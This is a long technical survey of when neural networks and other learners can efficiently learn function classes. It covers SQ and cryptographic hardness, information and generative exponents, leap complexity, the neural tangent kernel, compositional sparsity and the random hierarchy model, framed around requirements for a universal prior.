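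*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) constructs a family of networks with one hidden layer that are exactly uncorrelated with each other under Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent on squared error cannot learn them in polynomial time. Diakonikolas and three co-authors proved a similar bound the same year. For real-valued labels, both bounds cover only algorithms that use correlational queries, which estimate the average of y·g(x), but Goel and colleagues' bound covers every statistical query (SQ) algorithm when the labels are classes.

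General queries can do much more with real-valued labels. If distinct networks in a finite family almost never give the same output, a single example (x, y) almost always identifies the right one. A learner can number the networks and query the first binary digit of the number of the network that fits (x, y), then the second digit, and so on. A hundred queries would pick out one network among 2¹⁰⁰. Computing the answers to these queries could take impossibly long, but SQ bounds count only the number of queries. Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had noted this obstacle, and many researchers concluded that a full SQ bound would require noisy labels.

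Chen and colleagues avoided this obstacle by using two hidden layers. They converted parities to Gaussian inputs so that any two of the resulting networks give the same output on a substantial share of inputs. Every SQ algorithm for these networks needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial.

### Learners that escape the SQ bound

Parity without noise is easy for a learner that looks at individual examples. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 for whether S contains an odd or even number of the positions where the input has a 1. Suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 001 are labelled odd, even and odd. The third example shows that S contains position 3. The second then shows that S contains position 2, and the first shows that it does not contain position 1. Gaussian elimination solves such equations in polynomial time, and for 100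 bits it needs slightly more than 100 examples.

However, if each label is wrong with probability 10%, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is about 0.003%. The best known algorithm for noisy parity takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is only slightly better than exponential. When S has only k members, a learner can try every set of that size, which takes about n^k time. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm improves the exponent by more than a constant factor.

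The LLL algorithm gives a second exception. Song, Zadik and Bruna used it to learn periodic units without noise, which SQ algorithms and gradient descent cannot do. From an exact label, the learner can calculate γ·(w·x) up to its sign and an unknown whole number. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions are linearly dependent. This gives an equation that the unknown whole numbers must satisfy, and LLL can find those numbers.

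SQ hardness therefore doesn't rule out every efficient algorithm. But *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) observes that both exceptions exploit exact algebraic structure and fail with even a little noise. An agent with real sensors could rarely use them. For networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian noise, Li and colleagues leave open only the case of exponentially small noise.

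### Changes in 2026

Chen and colleagues posed as an open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn sums of ReLUs, meaning networks with one hidden layer in which every a_j is positive. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives such an algorithm for Gaussian inputs and units without the constants b_j. Its running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions, the number of units and 1/ε. This is consistent with the hardness results because the hard networks have units that cancel each other. Since the algorithm needs only correlational queries, the 2020 bounds rule out a direct extension to coefficients of both signs. It remains open whether some other polynomial-time method can learn those networks without noise when the constants b_j are zero.

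*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) studies a setting relevant to agents whose hypotheses are all somewhat wrong. Labels are arbitrary, and the learner must do nearly as well as the best halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. Even this single unit is hard to learn to high accuracy with Gaussian inputs, assuming that learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations modulo q, is hard.

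AI-written work has not yet refuted any assumption in the table. The RSA assumption was already the weakest, since Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would let a large quantum computer factor N. For lattices, ChatGPT and the cryptographer Nigel Smart produced a conditional attack on structured versions of learning with errors. Smart (2026) presents it in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* as a derivation for review, not a practical attack. It relies on a theorem from other preprints, and it would not make the hard networks efficiently learnable because its running time is subexponential but not polynomial.

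The National Security Agency has also urged organisations to upgrade their encryption after AI companies privately disclosed new weaknesses. Government agencies see no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports only rumours about P and NP.

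### Consequences for a universal prior

Under these assumptions, the class of all small networks fails Kosoy's learning requirement. So does any class that contains it, such as all fast programs, because a learner for the larger class would also learn the networks. Favouring simple hypotheses does not help, because the hard networks in Li and colleagues' reduction are also simple. They all apply the same zigzag function and differ only in a hidden direction, which takes a modest number of bits per dimension to describe.

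Chen and colleagues show that, if the learning with errors problem is hard, networks with some fixed number of layers remain hard to learn even when the learner can choose any input and see its exact label. Networks with one hidden layer can be learned efficiently this way when there is no noise.

The class fails the planning requirement too, because a network with one hidden layer can compute the reward in a version of the satisfiability game. If the agent sets each variable to 0 or 1, a unit that computes

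max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₄) − x₇)

outputs 1 if the clause "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇" is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit per clause and a coefficient of −1 on each, the highest possible reward is 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

One response to the hardness results is to require a weaker guarantee, such as Kosoy's epistemic regret bound. A learner could probably satisfy this bound without ever finding a random hidden direction or parity set, because these resemble a password or a seed. The results are therefore not a clear counterexample to Kosoy's conjecture about time-bounded priors.

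The other response is to look for a smaller class that excludes the hard networks but keeps the functions that occur in practice. Furman and colleagues argue that any explanation of deep learning that would work for arbitrary targets must be wrong, because networks can represent parity but cannot learn it by gradient descent. They study tree tensor networks, a simpler model that can also represent parity. If such a network can represent the target exactly, training can always reduce the error further without first increasing it, even if the target is parity. But learning can still stall at saddle points, where the error is almost flat. For parity on n bits, they find a saddle point so flat that moving a small distance r from it can reduce the error by only about r^(n/2), which is about 10⁻⁵⁰ when n = 100 and r = 0.1.

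## Functions that gradient descent learns efficiently

Ordinary training does find many functions, so one candidate for a smaller class is the set of functions it provably learns in polynomial time. Theorists have worked out parts of this set for simple inputs, usually random signs or independent Gaussian numbers. Which functions training learns efficiently depends heavily on whether the network's features change during training. A feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input and then combines linearly into the output, such as a hidden unit's value.

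### Training with fixed features

When gradient descent corrects a network's error on one input, it also changes the predictions for other inputs. Let f(x) be the network's output and θ₁, θ₂ and so on its weights. A small step on a training example x′ changes f(x) in proportion to the error at x′ times

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the weights. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced Θ, the neural tangent kernel, in 2018. It normally changes as the weights do. But if the network is extremely wide and starts with weights of a suitable size, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data, and Θ stays almost fixed. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives ∂f/∂θᵢ at the start of training.

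Fitting a linear model takes polynomial time. Kernel methods like this one can learn the product of k out of d random signs from about d^k examples, which is feasible for small k.

After n examples, the model's prediction is a weighted sum of the n kernel functions Θ(x, x₁), …, Θ(x, xₙ), which do not depend on the labels. Weighted sums of n such functions cannot closely approximate many more than n uncorrelated targets. If the input consists of d = 100 signs, there are 161,700 products of three distinct signs, all uncorrelated with each other. With 10,000 examples, the model's mean squared error, averaged over all these targets, is at least 93.8% of the error from always predicting zero.

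*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that this "lazy" regime "cannot be the crux of deep learning", because the kernel never adapts to the data. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) gives an example of a zigzag function built in L layers. The tangent kernel needs exponentially many examples in L to learn the function, although polynomially many contain enough information. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that the division into lazy training and feature learning may be too simple, and that the kernel is still a good baseline for very wide networks.

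### One hidden direction

The simplest targets for which feature learning helps have the form y = σ(w*·x), where x is a Gaussian input in d dimensions, σ is a known function and w* is a hidden vector of length 1. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied how a single unit σ(w·x) learns w* by online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes one step per example and never uses an example twice.

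Let m = w·w* be the correlation between the current and the hidden direction. The expected squared error is a constant minus

2 · (c₁²·m + c₂²·m² + c₃²·m³ + …),

where c_k is the correlation between σ(z) and the kth Hermite polynomial for a Gaussian number z. Up to scaling, the first three of these polynomials are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which c_k is not zero.

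In high dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to w*, with m around 1/√d. The gradient's pull towards w* is proportional to m^(k−1), or about d^(−(k−1)/2). Averaging n examples reduces the noise from around 1 to around 1/√n, so the noise shrinks to the size of the pull after about d^(k−1) examples. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that online SGD needs about d examples for k = 1, d·log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, up to further logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, d^(k−1) is a million examples for k = 3 and a billion for k = 4.

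Small changes to σ can greatly change how many examples gradient descent needs. The function z³ has information exponent 1, because it is correlated with z. Subtracting 3z removes this correlation and raises the exponent to 3, so the number of examples needed rises from about d to about d².

Ben Arous and colleagues showed that for k ≥ 2, gradient descent uses almost all of its examples to find a direction that is noticeably better than random. Once m is well above zero, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to finish learning.

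### Staircases

With several hidden variables, an easy part of the target can help the network find a harder part. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of d random signs,

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃,

where the learner does not know which three of the d inputs matter. Any method with fixed features needs about d³ examples for either one, but a network that changes its features learns the first much faster.

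To see why, consider a hidden unit that computes σ(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …) and has an outgoing weight of 1. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, and the weight uᵢ grows at the rate

E[y · xᵢ · σ′(u·x)],

where σ′ is the derivative of σ. Suppose that all the weights start at zero and that σ and its derivatives equal 1 at zero, so that σ′(s) is about 1 + s + s²/2 for small s. Since xᵢ² is always 1 and a product of different signs averages to zero, the staircase teaches the unit its three inputs one after another:

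1. The term x₁ makes u₁ grow at rate 1, so u₁ is about t after time t.
2. Multiplying x₁x₂ by x₂ leaves x₁, whose average product with σ′(u·x) is about u₁. The weight u₂ therefore grows at rate t and reaches about t²/2.
3. Multiplying x₁x₂x₃ by x₃ leaves x₁x₂, whose average product with σ′(u·x) is about u₁u₂. The weight u₃ grows at rate t³/2 and reaches about t⁴/8.

At t = 0.5, these estimates give weights of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008. Units with different outgoing weights develop different combinations of the three inputs, and fitting the target from them is a linear problem.

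If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, u₁ grows at a rate of about u₂u₃, u₂ at about u₁u₃ and u₃ at about u₁u₂. All three stay at zero if they start there. If they start at random values around 1/√d, the rates are around 1/d, which is 0.0001 for d = 10,000. By the same comparison with noise, the network needs about d² examples to detect a signal this small.

The merged-staircase property makes the difference precise. A target has this property if, when it is written as a sum of products of distinct inputs, the products can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new input. Abbe and colleagues proved that a function of a fixed number of inputs must have the property for wide two-layer networks to learn it from order d examples, in a regime where the weights move substantially. The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping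 x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ at the same time leaves this function unchanged, so training cannot distinguish x₃ from x₄.

### Leap complexity

For other functions, *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures the largest jump that the learner has to make, called the leap of the target. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds, when the products are ordered to make this number as small as possible. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because its last product adds four new inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the definition uses Hermite polynomials and counts each new input as many times as its degree.

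They conjecture that, except for some degenerate functions, online SGD with squared error takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn a function of leap L ≥ 2 and about d steps for leap 1. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Examples with fixed features | Examples with online SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d³ | d |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d³ | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d⁶ | d² |
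| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ |

In an experiment with d = 100 inputs and 300 hidden units, the target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, where each product included all the inputs from the previous one. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever the network learned the next product. The first product took roughly d steps, the next two took about d³ each and the last took about d⁴, which matches the conjecture.

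Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for certain polynomials of Gaussian inputs. Their proof applies to a training method that trains the two layers separately and keeps the weights from growing too large, though the experiments did not require these restrictions. For single products of k signs, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of the gradient matches the statistical query (SQ) bound.

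A small leap does not guarantee efficient learning if the number of relevant inputs grows. Suppose the target is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … + Px_P plus the product of some subset of these inputs. It has leap 1 because the first P terms reveal every relevant input. But the network still has to represent a product of possibly very many inputs, and training may not achieve this.

### Reusing data and changing the loss

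These results assume squared error and fresh data at every step, which limits gradient descent to correlational queries. A learner can sometimes be much more efficient by transforming the labels first.

The function y = z³ − 3z, where z = w*·x, has information exponent 3. The label exceeds 2 exactly when z does, so averaging all inputs whose labels exceed 2 gives the direction of w*. About 2.3% of examples have such labels, and a number of examples proportional to d gives a good estimate of the direction. Online SGD on squared error needs about d² examples.

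Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent k* as the smallest k ≥ 1 for which

E[h_k(z) | y]

is not zero for every label y (ignoring labels of total probability zero), where h_k is the kth Hermite polynomial. Equivalently, k* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. It is 1 for z³ − 3z. If the label is z times independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero whatever the input is, so the information exponent is infinite. Squaring the labels reveals z², and k* is 2.

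Damian and colleagues proved that efficient SQ algorithms need about d^(k*/2) examples when k* is at least 2, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm that matches this bound. With unlimited computing time, on the order of d examples would be enough. They also constructed smooth functions with any desired generative exponent, so label transformations do not make every σ easy.

Gradient descent can implicitly transform labels by reusing examples. A first step on an example (x, y) moves w by an amount proportional to y·σ′(w·x)·x. If the learner reuses the example, the next gradient contains σ′ evaluated at the new w, which depends on y, so the second step is a nonlinear function of the label. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch twice is enough to beat the limits set by the information exponent and the leap for many functions.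 Symmetric functions are an exception, because training takes longer to settle on one of several equally good directions.

Changing the loss can have a similar effect. With absolute error, for example, the gradient depends on the sign of the error, which is a nonlinear function of the label. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, show that how hard it is to find the relevant inputs depends crucially on the loss, and that gradient queries with squared error do no better than correlational queries.

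None of this makes x₁x₂x₃ easier for learners that rely on approximate averages. Its label y is always +1 or −1, so any function of y has the form a + by, and transforming the label adds no information.

For functions of one hidden direction, later work largely closed the gap between the SQ bound and what networks achieve. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives a polynomial-time, gradient-based algorithm for two-layer networks that matches the SQ bound up to logarithmic factors for every generative exponent. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to functions of several hidden directions. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that gradient descent on the whole dataset can learn a quadratic target from fewer examples than online SGD, which needs about d·log d.

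Other results show limits to these gains. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that under strong noise, efficient algorithms can need many examples to learn a function even when its generative exponent is small. According to *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024), transforming the labels reduces the number of examples needed to about d for any polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of directions. But if the target is a sum over d^γ directions, for any fixed γ > 0, the complexity for SQ algorithms can be an arbitrarily high power of d.

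### Deeper networks and transformers

Most of these theorems concern two-layer networks. Recent work on deeper networks relies on a similar idea, in which each layer learns features that make the next layer's task easier. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and Lee (2026) prove that a deep convolutional network can efficiently learn to label data generated by a layered random grammar. They train the network one layer at a time, which works if the label gives each intermediate layer a clear enough signal and the relevant features are at least weakly detectable.

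*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) considers networks that have to predict many labels at once. The simplest labels are signs of polynomials in the input, and the labels at each higher level are signs of polynomials in labels from the level below. Training layer by layer learns the levels in order. The simple labels play the same role as the lower terms of a staircase, but the training data has to include them. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) aims at more realistic training. It uses a chain of single-direction problems designed to require a deep network but to be learnable by ordinary backpropagation through all layers.

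*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) finds that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, face a difficulty much like that of a large leap. If the answer depends on r of the m input tokens in a way that can't be detected from any smaller subset, the gradient signal shrinks like m^(−r), and the number of examples needed grows like m^(2(r−1)). With r = 3 and m = 1,000, that is about 10¹² examples.

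Intermediate answers can remove this obstacle. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the parity of k out of n bits, where k is a fixed fraction of n. Noisy gradients fail to learn it from final answers alone, as they do for parity in general. But if the training data also contain parities of smaller groups, a transformer with log₂ k layers (six for 64 bits) learns it in log₂ k stages, with slightly more than n² examples per stage. The intermediate answers replace one leap of size k with many leaps of size 2, because each new parity combines two known ones.

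### Networks built to imitate any learner

If a designer may choose the starting weights freely, SGD on a suitable network of polynomial size can match the accuracy of any polynomial-time learning algorithm, as Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. The designer can construct the network and its starting weights in polynomial time without knowing the target function. The result still holds with a small amount of noise in the gradients.

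The network is in effect a computer that already contains the learning algorithm. Each SGD step uses one example, and the resulting weight change stores the example and advances the computation. Such a network can learn parities by carrying out Gaussian elimination, which networks with ordinary starting weights would not be expected to do.

The construction needs access to individual examples. Abbe and Sandon also proved that noisy gradient descent on the full data distribution cannot learn random products of k signs in polynomial time from any starting weights, unless k stays bounded. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) describes how the transition between these two cases depends on batch size. If a learner sees averages over batches of b examples with an error below 1/(2b) (0.005 for batches of 100), it can tell exactly how many examples in a batch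 have a given property and use such counts to reconstruct single examples.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary training, where the starting weights are random and contain no learning algorithm. But it shows that any proof that SGD fails on some learnable function must assume something about the network, its starting weights or the precision of its gradients. Abbe and colleagues therefore restrict their conjecture to fully connected networks whose random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The construction also doesn't provide a frugal universal prior, because the designer would first need an efficient learner for a rich enough class, which is still missing.

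### From predicting to planning

Functions of small leap meet Kosoy's requirements only in part. The number of examples needed to learn them depends on their structure, which the bound for UCRL2 did not take into account, but it can be large even when the function has a short description. Specifying six out of 1,000 inputs takes at most about 60 bits, yet online SGD needs around 10¹⁵ examples to learn their product. The class is also far from rich. The theorems mostly assume independent inputs and a few relevant directions, whereas neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly dependent and most of them may be relevant.

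Planning can be infeasible even for functions that a linear model learns easily. In the satisfiability game with three variables per clause and a penalty of 1 for each false clause, the reward is a polynomial of degree at most three. A linear model with fixed features can therefore learn it from random assignments in polynomial time, but planning is still NP-hard. If only a fixed number P of variables matter, the agent can try all 2^P settings, but this works only for a single decision, not a long sequence.

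The guarantees also concern the average error on inputs that the learner does not choose. An agent looks for the actions its model rates highest, and these may lead to very unusual inputs. A model with a small average error can be badly wrong on those inputs, and none of these theorems provides a way for the agent to explore and discover such errors.

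## Hierarchical structure in data as an explanation of deep learning

Functions of a few hidden directions cannot explain networks that recognise faces or write code. A more ambitious explanation of deep learning is that real tasks consist of small parts arranged in layers, as sentences consist of phrases and phrases of words. On this view, deep networks can learn these parts and combine them. If so, a class of layered functions might be rich enough to describe the world and structured enough to be learned.

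### Compositional sparsity

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base this explanation on a property called compositional sparsity. A function of d variables has this property if it is a combination of smaller functions whose number is at most polynomial in d, and each smaller function has at most c inputs, for some small constant c. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives the example

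((x₁x₂)(x₃x₄)) · ((x₅x₆)(x₇x₈)),

which takes seven multiplications of two numbers each.

Deep networks can represent such functions compactly. Suppose the function has d variables and its parts are reasonably smooth, with two inputs each. To approximate the function to within ε, a deep network with the same layout needs about d/ε² weights, while a network with one hidden layer can need about 1/ε^d. For eight variables and ε = 0.1, these come to 800 and 100 million weights, ignoring constants.

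The central theorem is that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The proof turns a computation into a circuit:

1. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on a tape of cells. What a cell contains after one step depends only on a few nearby cells and on the machine's internal state.
2. Write out the tape after every step, one row below another. Each cell is then a small function of a few entries in the row above, so the whole computation is a circuit of polynomial size.
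3. If a gate has many inputs, replace it with a tree of two-input gates. An "and" of 12 inputs becomes 11 smaller "and" gates.
4. A neural network can imitate each gate with a few units. For bits x and y, for example, "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1).

This theorem covers too many functions to explain which ones are learnable. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can distinguish it from a table of random entries. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali constructed one in 1986 from a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. Their function applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the output if the first input bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half and chooses again using the second bit, and so on for every input bit. For a 100-bit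 input, the function consists of the same small program applied 100 times. This structure is highly layered, but a fast learner that predicted the function's values noticeably better than chance would break the generator.

Parity is another example, and it doesn't involve cryptography. Computing the parity of n bits takes only n − 1 two-input gates, but ordinary gradient descent fails to learn it. Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity makes a function efficient to represent but does not by itself make it efficient to learn.

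### Seeing the intermediate results

They answer that a class of functions that is hard to learn in the worst case still contains many easier subclasses, such as staircase functions, and that training often has help in finding the parts. The network's design can provide some of that help. In a convolutional network, which processes images, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. Danhofer and colleagues attribute much of the network's success to this restriction rather than to its use of the same filter everywhere.

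Data that contain intermediate results help even more. A two-input gate has only four possible inputs, so a learner that sees every gate's inputs and output can easily learn the whole circuit. More generally, a learner can learn any efficiently computable function from separate training sets for each of its parts. Eran Malach proved a similar theorem in 2023 for models that predict the next token, the unit of text that language models process. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models reason better when they write out their steps, and they suggest that ordinary text already contains many such steps. They also cite evidence that a model can take intermediate steps internally. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "Texas" before it answered "Austin".

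However, the theorem about separate training sets assumes that somebody has already found the parts. It even applies to pseudorandom functions, because the intermediate values of the computation would reveal the key. So the explanation depends on how many intermediate results real data contain. Danhofer and colleagues leave open how much of this help learners need and whether gradient descent can find the parts on its own.

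Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, makes the stronger claim that gradient descent avoids the curse of dimensionality because the number of parameters does not grow exponentially. This doesn't follow, since a network for a pseudorandom function also has only polynomially many parameters. Poggio also predicts that if the feed-forward layers of transformers consist of parts with few inputs, engineers should be able to remove most of the weights in these layers with little loss of accuracy. Successful pruning would show that the trained network is sparse, but not how training found it.

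### The random hierarchy model

Image and language data may have a property that ciphers lack, namely that small parts of the input already carry some information about the answer. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues studied this possibility with the random hierarchy model, which they published in *Physical Review X* in 2024. It generates labelled strings of symbols as follows:

1. Pick one of n_c labels at random.
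2. Replace the label with a string of s high-level features. Each label has m such strings, which are synonyms, and the model picks one at random.
3. Replace each feature with one of its own m strings of s lower-level features, and repeat until there have been L rounds of replacement.

The rules are chosen at random but stay the same for the whole dataset, and no string stands for two different features. The learner gets only the label and the final string, which has d = s^L symbols.

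For example, with eight labels, eight features per level, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, each label generates strings of eight symbols through seven choices, each among eight synonyms. There are therefore 8·8⁷, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

Swapping a pair of symbols for a synonym never changes the label. A network that recognises synonyms can therefore treat them alike, which shortens the string by a factor of s and leaves a problem with one level fewer. It can recognise them from the data because synonyms have the same statistical relationship with the label. Each extra level weakens this relationship by a factor of about √m, and detecting a relationship √m times weaker takes m times as many examples. The number of examples needed is therefore about

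n_c · m^L.

In the example this is 4,096. A fourth level would raise it to about 33,000, while the number of possible inputs would rise to about 3 × 10¹⁴. For fixed m and s, m^L is a fixed power of the input length d (here d³), so the requirement is polynomial in d.

Cagnetta and colleagues found in experiments that the number of examples deep convolutional networks needed followed this formula. The networks' internal representations stopped distinguishing synonyms at about that number of examples. The number of examples shallow networks needed grew exponentially with the input length.

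The formula holds for typical random rules but can fail badly for particular ones. Suppose there are two symbols, where 0 becomes 00 or 11 and 1 becomes 01 or 10. The label is then the parity of the string. With two or more levels, every pair of symbols occurs equally often with either label, so the learner has no correlations to start from. The formula predicts that about 2d examples are enough, but gradient descent will not learn the parity of a long string from any feasible number of examples. These tasks are learnable when the parts correlate with the label, and a layered structure does not guarantee that they do.

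Planning is also easier in this model than in the satisfiability game, where it is hard because the same variable appears in many clauses. Here the parts form a tree, so an agent that knows the rules can construct a string with any label by generating it from the top down. But the class is far from universal, because every input has the same fixed tree.

### From labels to language

Cagnetta and Wyart also applied the model to predicting missing tokens. In their model and in real text, correlations between tokens weaken with distance. A learner with P examples can detect only correlations stronger than about 1/√P, so more data let it use more distant context and learn higher levels of the hierarchy.

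In real languages, some constructions are far more common than others. In 2025, Cagnetta, Hyunmo Kang and Wyart gave the rules frequencies that follow a power law. These frequencies determine how quickly the error falls with more data when the task is to classify strings. In next-token prediction, they affect only the details of the learning curve, and its overall slope depends on the hierarchy.

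In 2026, Cagnetta, Allan Raventós, Surya Ganguli and Wyart derived such a slope directly from the statistics of text. Suppose correlations between tokens n positions apart fall like n^(−β), and the benefit of extending the context beyond n tokens falls like n^(−γ). Setting n^(−β) equal to 1/√P shows that P examples make about P^(1/(2β)) tokens of context usable. The remaining avoidable loss should then fall like

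P^(−γ/(2β)).

With no adjustable parameters, the prediction closely matched the learning curves of small GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. This is good evidence that correlations control how fast language models learn. It is weaker evidence for hierarchy, because the formula requires only the two power laws, regardless of what produces them.

### How layers correct one another

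In the random hierarchy model, a network can finish learning one level before it starts on the next. In other tasks, the lower layers may at first learn slightly wrong features. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed in 2020 how the higher layers can help fix these features, a process they call backward feature correction.

Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers and the target is

y = x₁x₂ + 0.1·(x₁x₂)².

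The first layer can compute only quadratic functions of the inputs, and the second can square what the first produces. Ideally, the first layer would learn x₁x₂. But the quadratic function that fits y best is

x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁² + 0.1x₂² − 0.1,

so a first layer trained alone learns a distorted feature. Squaring this feature still gives a rough version of (x₁x₂)². Once the second layer supplies that term, the first layer no longer has to make up for it, and further training moves its feature towards x₁x₂. The second layer then becomes more accurate too.

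Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a variant of gradient descent can learn a class of hierarchical functions in polynomial time when it trains all the layers together, even if the number of layers grows slowly with the number of inputs. They also proved that kernel methods cannot learn this class efficiently, and knew of no simpler algorithm that could. The class is fairly special, since each level has to contribute much less to the output than the level below it. Ren, Dandi and Lee's result on layer-by-layer training shows that joint training is not always necessary.

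### The sawtooth gap

Ganguli and Constantinescu measure how much a learner loses if it cannot adapt its features to a layered target. Their target is a sawtooth function of one variable, made by applying the tent function

τ(z) = 2·max(0, z) − 4·max(0, z − ½)

The function is a tent map applied L times in a row. The tent rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0. Each further application doubles the number of peaks, so L applications give 2^(L−1) peaks. A network with L layers of two units can represent the function exactly.

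The tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose features stay fixed, strongly favours smooth functions. When the input is a point on a circle, the weight it gives to a wave with k oscillations falls like 1/k², and making the network deeper changes this only by a constant factor. From this, Ganguli and Constantinescu derive that the kernel needs at least on the order of 4^L examples to learn the sawtooth. For networks with L layers of width w and a limit R on the size of their weights, they show that the best possible method has a squared error between about

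L·w²·R²/n and L²·w²·R²/n

after n examples, up to a logarithmic factor. For the sawtooth, w = 2 and R = 6L, so about 144·L⁴ examples are enough for a given accuracy. With L = 20, that is 23 million, while 4^L is about a trillion.

The figure of 4^L is probably too high, because the proof applies a bound for the hardest function in a large set to one particular function. In one dimension this kernel behaves much like drawing straight lines between neighbouring examples, which should recover the sawtooth from a modest multiple of 2^L examples. With far fewer examples it would miss most of the peaks, so the gap is still exponential.

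A more serious limitation is that trained networks can fall far short of the best possible method. Ganguli and Constantinescu trained networks on the sawtooth, a tiny layered function, with various depths, widths, activation functions and optimisers. Once L reached about 5, none of the networks did better than always predicting the average.

They therefore measured the gap on parities of a few bits, which gradient descent can learn. For the product of four out of 30 signs, an ordinary two-layer network reached an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ after 10,000 examples. The kernel's error stayed at about 1, the same as always predicting zero. According to their theory, the kernel needs on the order of 30⁴, or 810,000, examples. The network had no such advantage on smooth cosine waves, where the kernel was more accurate with 5,000 examples.

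### Learning long computations from short ones

A learner that knows how a task divides into steps can save a great deal of data. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, a paper mainly from Microsoft Research, prove this for semiautomata. A semiautomaton starts in some state and reads a word one symbol at a time, applying the same unknown rule

s_t = π(s_{t−1}, w_t)

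at every step, where w_t is the t-th symbol. The learner has to predict the state after T steps. During training it can ask for the state after any number of steps, and each answer counts as one label.

Let d measure the complexity of the class of possible rules, which is at most the number of bits needed to single out one rule. A learner that always queries every intermediate state needs on the order of d·T labels. A learner that queries only final states also needs about d·T labels in the worst case, and its computation can be intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

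Suppose the learner instead divides the sequence into T/τ blocks of τ steps and trains a model to predict the end of a block from its start. Running this model T/τ times in a row covers the whole sequence, but any mistake can make the final answer wrong. For the final answer to be right three times out of four, the model may fail on at most a fraction τ/(4T) of blocks. Training one model to that accuracy in the usual way would cancel the benefit of dividing the sequence.

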